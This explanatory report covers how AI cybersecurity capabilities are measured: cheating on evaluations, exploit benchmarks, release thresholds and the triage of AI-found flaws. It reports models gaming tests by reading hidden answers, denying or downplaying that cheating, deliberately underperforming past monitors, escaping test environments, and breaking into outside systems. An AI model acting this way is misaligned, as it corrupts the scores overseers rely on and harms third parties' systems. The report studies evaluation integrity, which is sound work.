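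If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and about 5% to 10% for Mythos Preview. The difference between these two is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. The rates also did not rise or fall consistently with the models' abilities. AISI thinks the way a company trains its model has a substantial effect.

These percentages can't simply be subtracted from the models' scores, because they count attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff read the run records before publishing any result, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published score, but they can only rule out cheating they would notice. The monitor may also have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher than those in the table.

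Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models didn't always acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was also of limited use, because it often didn't mention the forbidden action. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

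In the most extreme case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so no agent could solve it. The model kept trying and eventually attempted to reach AISI's own test systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Agents left their test environments on other occasions in 2026, so testers need secure environments to protect other people's systems as well as the scores.

### How one model got three estimates

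Once testers have found the runs in which an agent cheated, they have to decide how to count them. Suppose an agent solves a task properly in 40 of 100 runs, succeeds by cheating in 20 and fails in 40. Its score is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 60% if they count it as success and 50% if they discard the 20 runs with cheating.

The choice of how to count the runs made a much bigger difference in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are general software work rather than searches for vulnerabilities, but scoring them involves the same choice.

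METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In some runs, for example, the model got access to hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
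| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

The estimates differ so much partly because the longest tasks strongly influence the curve. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of these tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Discarding the run assumes the model would have done about as well on that task as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting the run as a success credits the model for something the test was not meant to measure.

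METR does not consider any of the three figures from its independent test a robust measurement. It therefore relied partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Remedies and what they cost

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reading the records of runs whenever testers evaluate a new model, because the model may find new ways to cheat. People can't read every record in full, and a small sample may miss rare cases. CAISI therefore has several language models review the records and combines their verdicts. While developing the system, CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, since people could dismiss the false alarms but would never see the cases the models missed.

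The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. Without it, they often mistook legitimate solutions to CTF challenges for cheating, because flags can be hidden in many ways. Agents can also find published solutions, so CAISI suggests that benchmark makers share them only on request. Human checking takes time, and AISI worries that testers will face pressure to skip it as companies release models faster.

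#### Internet access

Blocking the internet prevents an agent from looking up answers, but it also removes ordinary tools. CAISI's agents mostly used the internet to install software. In cybersecurity tests, they also read documentation and used a public database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites. These limits could still underrate a model that would make good use of the rest of the web in practice.

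Testers also need to report which rule they used. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, with internet access while others ran it without. It learned this from other testers' published records, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred setting.

#### Loopholes and rules

Testers can remove leftover files that contain answers, prevent agents from changing the files used for grading, and add checks that the agents don't know about. A new version of CVE-Bench closes several loopholes. Such repairs make the test fairer, but scores on the repaired version can't be compared with scores on the old one.

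Clear rules also help. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench did not require agents to use the specified vulnerability. They also forbade looking up any additional information, which was too strict, since CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code. The new rules allow agents to inspect the code, forbid them to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the vulnerability, and state that an attempt fails if it causes the effect without using the specified vulnerability. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms from the automatic reviewers.

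Rules make scores fairer only if testers enforce them, because otherwise a model that ignores the rules can outscore one that follows them. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if cheating is rare and automatically counting them as failures if it is common. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this choice can affect the score, so testers should publish the number of affected runs and the score under each method.

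#### Published records and private tasks

Published run records let outsiders check a score. After users found a loophole in SWE-bench Verified that could reveal later fixes, they used the public records to see how much it had affected the leaderboard. But complete records can give away the answers. CAISI therefore suggests publishing the records for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private.

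Private tasks make it harder for vendors to tune to the benchmark and keep agents from finding the answers online, but they don't stop agents from gaming the grader. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was not public and included some private tasks, yet agents still found ways to pass without exploiting the intended vulnerability.

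## Measuring the upper limit of a model's ability

Underrating a static analysis tool may lead a buyer to choose the wrong product, but underrating an AI model may lead its developer to release it without enough protection against misuse. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and AISI points out that nobody can undo the release.

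Before a company releases a model, a dangerous-capability evaluation has to estimate the best the model can do. This is difficult because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with another attempt or better tools.

### One attempt or ten

Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Its pass@10 is therefore about 65%.

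This formula works for a single task but not for an average score. Suppose a model averages 10% on a benchmark with ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts will raise its score to about 65%. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, ten attempts will leave its score at 10%. The average for single attempts is the same in both cases, so testers have to run the extra attempts to find out how much the score will rise.

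Pass@10 is usually the better measure of danger, because attackers can often discard failed attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that someone attacking a live target may get only one try. But that attacker can have the model make many attempts in private and then use the best exploit, so the exploit's reliability matters more than the model's.

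*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model three runs at each bug and combines its successes, but counts an exploit only if it works in three rounds with different random values. *ExploitGym* allows one attempt per task. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities in *ExploitGym*, more than any other model. When the researchers combined the successes of all their agents, including some longer runs, the total rose to 239. An attacker who could use several models, or try again, could exploit more vulnerabilities than the best model did in one attempt.

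### Budgets and tools

*ExploitGym* normally stops an agent after two hours, but the researchers also gave two Anthropic models six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The two-hour limit therefore measured the older model fairly well but underrated the newer one, so testers can't assume that a time limit that was ample last year is still long enough.

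Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns instead of a fixed time. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit penalises models on slow servers and a spending limit penalises expensive ones. As evidence, they cite *ExploitGym*, where one model took eight times as many turns as another within the two-hour limit.

Most of that difference comes from how long each model kept working rather than how fast it worked. Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls, an average of 54 per task, but it also stopped after an average of 14 minutes, often because it had classified the flaw as unexploitable. The fastest model made only about 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest. A turn limit would also bias the comparison, because some models write about three times as much per turn as others.

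The program that connects a model to its tools also affects the result. Lee and Brumley first ran GPT-5.5 in the same simple program they used for every model, at an average cost of $51 per run, and it never achieved a complete exploit. In OpenAI's own Codex CLI, it achieved one, and the average cost fell to $10.

They also tried automatically reminding models to submit their work or keep going. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained partial control of the software's memory on 22 bugs, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight. Gemini also had about three times as many connection failures, which ended some runs early. Mythos Preview's complete exploits fell from 18 to 16, but the two sets of runs together produced 21. Testers who want an upper limit should try several set-ups and combine the successes, even though this makes models harder to compare.

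### Refusals and deliberate failure

Unlike a static analysis tool, a language model may refuse the task it is being tested on, such as writing an exploit. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the vulnerabilities in *ExploitGym* when OpenAI switched off its safety filters for the test. With the usual filters and ordinary instructions, it exploited none. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had made any tool calls.

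The 120 is an estimate of what somebody could do after getting past the filters or stealing the model. The zero shows that the filters work against a direct request, but not how well they would work against a disguised one. Switching off the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training, so GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks.

Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST. This makes the tests more dangerous. OpenAI models were being tested on *ExploitGym* when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

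A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it isn't evidence that the model sandbags without encouragement.

### Searching for unknown vulnerabilities

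By April 2026 Mythos Preview had mostly saturated Anthropic's tests, including *Cybench*. Carlini and colleagues turned to searching for unknown vulnerabilities in real software, partly because a model can solve a task about a known flaw by recalling reports from its training data. Unknown flaws have no such reports, although the model may have learned from similar flaws in other programs.

The team gave each copy of the model a different file to search and concentrated on memory flaws in operating systems, browsers and other heavily tested programs. People have already found most of the easy flaws in such software, so finding a new one is good evidence of skill. Sanitizers can also confirm memory flaws automatically. The team sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox from the older Opus 4.6, and all were correct.

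About a thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, also found several vulnerabilities, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by the time Anthropic published its results. Outside experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%.

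Those percentages may not apply to the thousands of unreviewed reports, because Anthropic sent the most severe ones for review first. Like *CyberGym*, the search mostly left out logic errors.

Outsiders could not check most of the findings in April, because developers had patched fewer than 1% of them and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that it existed in April by comparing it with the hash, but until then the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real.

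#### A count without a denominator

Nobody can calculate recall on production software, because the total number of flaws is unknown. Thirty findings in OpenBSD might be nearly all of its remaining flaws or only a small fraction. The number of findings also depends on how much the testers spend. Every patch makes the next model's search harder, so a better model could find fewer flaws than its predecessor did.

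Testers can avoid some of these problems by running several models on the same software with the same budget. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many flaws exist. Anthropic does this with about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the programs. Testers rate the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 only once, while Mythos Preview produced ten level 5 crashes on fully patched software.

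Irregular's FrontierCyber sets a goal for each task, such as running code on a particular system, and lets the model look for a way to achieve it. The targets are current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on 226 of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86.

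| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predicted difficulties are a rough guide at best. A fixed number of challenges lets us calculate a success rate, but that rate isn't recall, and some of the goals may be impossible.

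The collection also changes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, in an earlier version of the collection. It solved 15% of the newer version. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 38% with the older figure would exaggerate the improvement.

### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and two benchmarks published in May 2026 measure whether a model can exploit one. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say earlier public tests of this ability were too easy for Mythos Preview.

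#### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* has 520 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to use these to build an attack that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret flag. A language model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw.

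The main results come from tests with common security defences switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Got the flag by any route | Exploited the intended flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
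| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The first column suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The second column matters more for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. In some runs, the agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched for another, so the test also recorded some discoveries. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 tasks to 16 when every flag counts.

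The two models also ran under slightly different conditions. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Anthropic ran that model's tests and used only one judge, based on Claude, to check which flaw each attack had used. In a comparison with human experts on 58 runs, that judge made two mistakes, both times crediting an attack that had used an unrelated flaw. A second judge, based on GPT-5.5, made no mistakes on the same runs. The 157 may therefore be too high, but probably only slightly.

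Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit and the researchers don't have a working exploit for each one. A score of 157 is 17.5% of all the tasks but could be a much larger share of the solvable ones.

#### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* uses only 41 bugs, all in the browser engine V8, but keeps the engine's normal defences on. The agent gets the patch for each bug, as an attacker might when targeting users who haven't installed it. Lee and Brumley divide the attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. An automatic grader checks each step using random values that the agent can't predict.

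The table covers four of these stages and shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each one in the simple set-up. V8's sandbox is supposed to stop a fault in the engine from affecting the rest of the program's memory.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Partial control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
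| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had only checked whether a model could trigger the bug, Mythos Preview would have scored 37 and GPT-5.5 would have scored 27. The difference between them is much larger in the later stages. Those stages also show where the weaker models stopped, which gives some warning of how close they are to a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview was by far the most expensive model, at an average of $204 per run.

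*ExploitBench* was useful for testing the strongest models for less than four months. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built another test set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and during the test it found and exploited two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

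Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They avoided memorisation by using 12 exploits that became public after the training data of every tested model ended. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, so the test was too easy to measure the upper limit of its ability.

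### AISI's time horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, as METR does for general software work. In each task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's results, AISI calculates the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

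AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on results since late 2024. The horizon becomes 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. The newer estimate changes little when any one model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

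Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that Lyptus Research did with ten security professionals. The study puts the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, for tasks that models complete half the time. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for METR's software tasks. These studies use different tasks, so their rough agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from one unusual set of tasks. However, they all measure difficulty by how long people take, and some tasks that take people a long time are easy for AI.

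AISI's time horizon measures progress rather than the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the results therefore understate what the models can do. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

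Even with the cap, there are too few long tasks to find the model's upper limit. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so nobody can tell from these results whether it would start to fail on tasks that take 20 hours or 200.

For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. It allows up to 100 million tokens on these and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. A later version of Mythos Preview solved a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. An earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, so an estimate made before release applies only to the version tested.

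### From scores to release decisions

Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available in April 2026, and one of its main reasons was the model's skill at writing exploits. The company instead gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix vulnerabilities first.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal thresholds, called High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

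- It can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition contains a benchmark score, so people have to judge what counts as "many" systems and how well protected they must be. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model that became GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September it decided the model met the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

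OpenAI cited the perfect score on *ExploitBench* and the results on the newer V8 vulnerabilities. It also cited tests led by security experts, in which the model broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the first condition requires the model to work without human help.

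Irregular was more cautious, concluding that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The model exploited a browser in Irregular's tests, but with the browser's sandbox switched off. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because a model may fail in one set-up and succeed in another. For the same reason, OpenAI's successes are better evidence of the model's upper limit than Irregular's failures.

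#### Zero Energy

AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides stronger evidence on the second condition. It reports results from AISI's hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

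Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

No security team was watching the network during the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even a 74% chance of breaking into such a network for a few hundred dollars would be alarming, so more runs would add little to the case for strong safeguards. Testing the model against active defenders would be more useful.

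### The US government's classified test

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise a requirement for companies to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

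The government finished the framework by early August, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026). However, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) says companies reviewed the current draft at a meeting on 4 August, and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that an official quoted around the same time would not say which measures the tests would use or how the government would disclose results.

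The government had already intervened without a framework. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security. So a company might have good reasons to take part in a voluntary test.

#### What secrecy protects

Secrecy has advantages. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of skill at cyberattacks could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems. Secret tasks are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, and a company that doesn't know the threshold can't adjust a model to score just below it.

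But outsiders can't check whether the tests work or whether the NSA treats companies alike. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended a briefing on the framework, and that smaller and open-source developers worry that the rules will favour the large firms' closed models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Supporters reply that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late.

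A classified test will probably have errors, as earlier tests did, and far fewer people will be able to find them. Toolmakers could help find the errors in Juliet's answer key because the NSA had made the suite public, and readers know about the mistake in Zero Energy because AISI disclosed it. An error that makes models look weaker than they are could lead the government to leave a dangerous model outside the framework.

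The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks. The government could keep the tasks classified and still publish how many attempts and how large a budget each model gets, whether its safeguards are on, and how often reviewers find errors in the grading. It could also let independent researchers with security clearance examine the tasks. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but lets the agencies decide what is appropriate.

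## Measuring usefulness to defenders

Software maintainers need to know how many hours of their own work it takes to turn a system's reports into repaired code. They learn little about this from an estimate of the most a model can do. The hours depend heavily on how rare flaws are, and flaws are far more common in most test suites than in real software.

### Rare flaws and false alarms

Suppose a tool catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows its results on a test suite where half the functions are flawed and on a project where one in 1,000 is. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that labelling 50 warnings by hand took about 20 hours, so the last row assumes 24 minutes per warning.

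| | Half the functions flawed | One in 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Flawed functions | 500 | 100 |
| Correct warnings | 450 | 90 |
| False alarms | 25 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 2% |
| Checking time per real flaw | 25 minutes | 23 hours |

The tool is equally good in both columns. But in the second project, somebody has to check 5,085 warnings, about a year's work, to find 90 flaws. Most teams would give up long before the end and get no protection from the correct warnings they hadn't read.

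Raising recall to 100%, so that the tool caught every flaw, would reduce the checking time only from 23 hours to about 20. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce it to less than three hours.

The rate of one in 1,000 is hypothetical, but real software can come fairly close. In the programs that Lipp and colleagues studied, about one function in 250 contained a known vulnerability. At that rate, the tool's precision would be about 7%.

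In a related argument summarised by InfoQ (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek says that static analysis tools produce large numbers of hypothetical bugs that take people a lot of work to sort, and that fuzzers produce crashes that can remain unresolved for months. He says an AI agent can do part of this work by testing whether a suspected flaw is real and explaining how an attacker's input would reach it.

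### Filtering warnings with AI agents

Xiong and Zhang tested whether agents can do this sorting for static analysis tools. They ran four free tools (CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern) on the OWASP Benchmark, where 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs (98.3%) drew a warning from at least one tool. They then gave agents the flagged programs and the warnings, and asked whether each reported vulnerability was real. They combined three agent programs (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) with three models, and also tried each model with a single prompt and no tools. They disabled web browsing where they could, so that agents would not look up the answers.

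The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut the false-alarm rate from 98.3% to 6.3%. With a single prompt, the same model cut it only to 23.0%. Agents have an advantage because they can open other files. In one case, given a single prompt, the model assumed that a value came from the user, while the agent opened a helper file and found that the value never changed. The file also contained a description of the value as a safe source, a hint that would rarely appear in real code.

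DeepSeek Chat did no better as an agent. Xiong and Zhang found 145 safe programs that it had judged correctly from a single prompt but wrongly with SWE-agent. It had moved from checking the warning to looking for anything wrong with the program, such as error messages that reveal too much. Some of these problems may have been real, but the warning was not about them.

A filter can also discard real flaws. When Xiong and Zhang ran the best combination on the suite's vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411, or 22%. It dismissed 77% of the weak-encryption flaws and 85% of the weak-hashing flaws, but no more than 2.4% of command injection, SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws.

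At these rates, the filter would cut the 5,085 warnings in the earlier example to about 390, of which 70 would be real. Checking time would fall from 23 hours per real flaw to just over two hours, and the agent would cost about $760 at its average of 15 cents a warning. But the filter would hide 20 of the 90 flaws the tool had found. That loss is probably acceptable for a team that could never have read 5,085 warnings, but not for one whose product has to be free of such flaws.

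#### Real projects

The results were less impressive on real Java code. CodeQL gave 3,426 warnings on 79 old versions of open-source projects. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 of these warnings and judged 19 to be real and 31 to be false alarms. The table shows five of the combinations they tried, with the last column calculated from their figures. Some runs did not finish.

| Model and agent program | False alarms removed | Real warnings dismissed |
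|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5, Aider | 93% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 77% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 68% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 39% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 93%, but that combination also dismissed two-thirds of the real warnings. A filter that dismissed every warning would score 100% in the first column, so evaluators should always publish both numbers.

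The labels are also open to dispute. One person assigned most of them and counted a warning as real if it described the code accurately, whether or not an attacker could use the flaw. GPT-5 may have applied a stricter standard.

Xiong and Zhang then tested the best combination from the OWASP Benchmark on 50 warnings from five C and C++ projects. It removed 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of the 28 real warnings. With a single prompt, the model removed eight false alarms, and it did no better when the prompt included the files the agent had opened. The agent's advantage came from investigating in steps, not just from having more code to read.

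But at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were about unused variables. An agent can check whether a variable is used by searching the file for its name, and the answer usually has little to do with security. The 95.5% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent would judge a difficult warning about memory or permissions.

#### Checking for memorised labels

The OWASP answer key is public, so the models might have memorised it. To check, Xiong and Zhang gave each model only the name of a test case, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and asked whether the program was vulnerable. The three models were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time. Always answering "vulnerable" would have been right 51.6% of the time, so the test gave no sign that the models had memorised which label goes with each name.

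This check can't detect whether a model could still recognise the suite's recurring templates from the code itself. The researchers also searched 15,636 run records for phrases such as "memorized" and found no output acknowledging memorisation, but a model can use memorised material without its output showing it. The C and C++ projects provide better evidence against memorisation, because their fixes appeared 10 to 12 months after the model's known training cutoff.

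### From candidates to repaired software

Ordinary software comes with no list of its real flaws, so a published total may count candidates, confirmed flaws, reports that maintainers accepted, or repairs. These numbers can differ widely. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. Some of the others may have been duplicates rather than mistakes, but people or tools still had to sort them, and the total of 99 does not reflect that work.

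#### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that a single run had validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each vulnerability could let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) explains that the agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. People still had to review the patches, so the figure of 948 counts confirmed flaws, not repairs.

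OpenAI paid $1.2 million in API fees to use the models. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. Dividing by all 1,724 reproduced flaws would give about $700. Fadilpašić reports that a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, and leaving those out raises the cost to about $1,900 per new flaw.

None of these figures include the cost of the staff who built the system, of reviewing and testing the patches, or of getting updates to users. If each patch took a maintainer four hours at $100 an hour, reviewing all 948 would take about 3,800 hours and add nearly a third to the bill. Most of that cost would fall on people who did not choose to start the project.

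The agents also searched only 2.8 million lines of the kernel, about 7% of the total, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian account of the run. They chose the most promising parts, so multiplying 948 by 14 would not give a sound estimate of how many such flaws the kernel has. OpenNET also reports that only 21 of the exploits for taking control worked in a more tightly secured set-up that Google uses for a contest. The danger of a confirmed flaw therefore depends a good deal on how people configure their systems.

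Serious flaws can require a lot of human work that an API bill doesn't include. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies spent two months preparing fixes and protections for critical PHP vulnerabilities, with the maintainers leading the repair work.

#### Anthropic's findings and Firefox

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do, has published the most detailed figures. By 2 November, it had led to roughly one repair for every ten confirmed findings, and one for every 60 candidate findings. The 94.2% precision that Anthropic reports does not account for the time reviewers and maintainers spent.

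Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives even lower numbers in a sceptical account. Anthropic opened a public ledger in May with 1,611 findings, and Garrity counted only 27 released patches for them by 21 July. But Garrity also linked 126 CVEs to Anthropic's findings around the same time. A CVE usually appears with a fix, so the ledger probably missed many repairs.

An auditor's reports can be much easier to handle when somebody checks them first. All 112 reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla about Firefox were correct, so Mozilla had no false alarms from them to deal with. But that figure leaves out the candidates Anthropic discarded and the time Mozilla spent on repairs, so it is evidence that the reports were useful, not that the whole process took little work.

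#### curl and the Linux maintainers

The maintainers of curl have had a more mixed experience, rejecting more than half of the published reports credited to Anthropic. *The First CVE Wave* (2026) relays a count by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, in which only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview initially reported was a valid CVE.

Five reports are far too few to estimate a rate, and a report that doesn't deserve a CVE can still describe a bug worth fixing. But the gap between curl's results and Anthropic's 94.2% probably also reflects different standards. A reviewer may accept a finding because the fault exists, while a maintainer, who knows how people use the program, may reject it because the fault doesn't violate any security guarantee. The maintainer's verdict should matter more to defenders, since the maintainer decides whether anything gets fixed.

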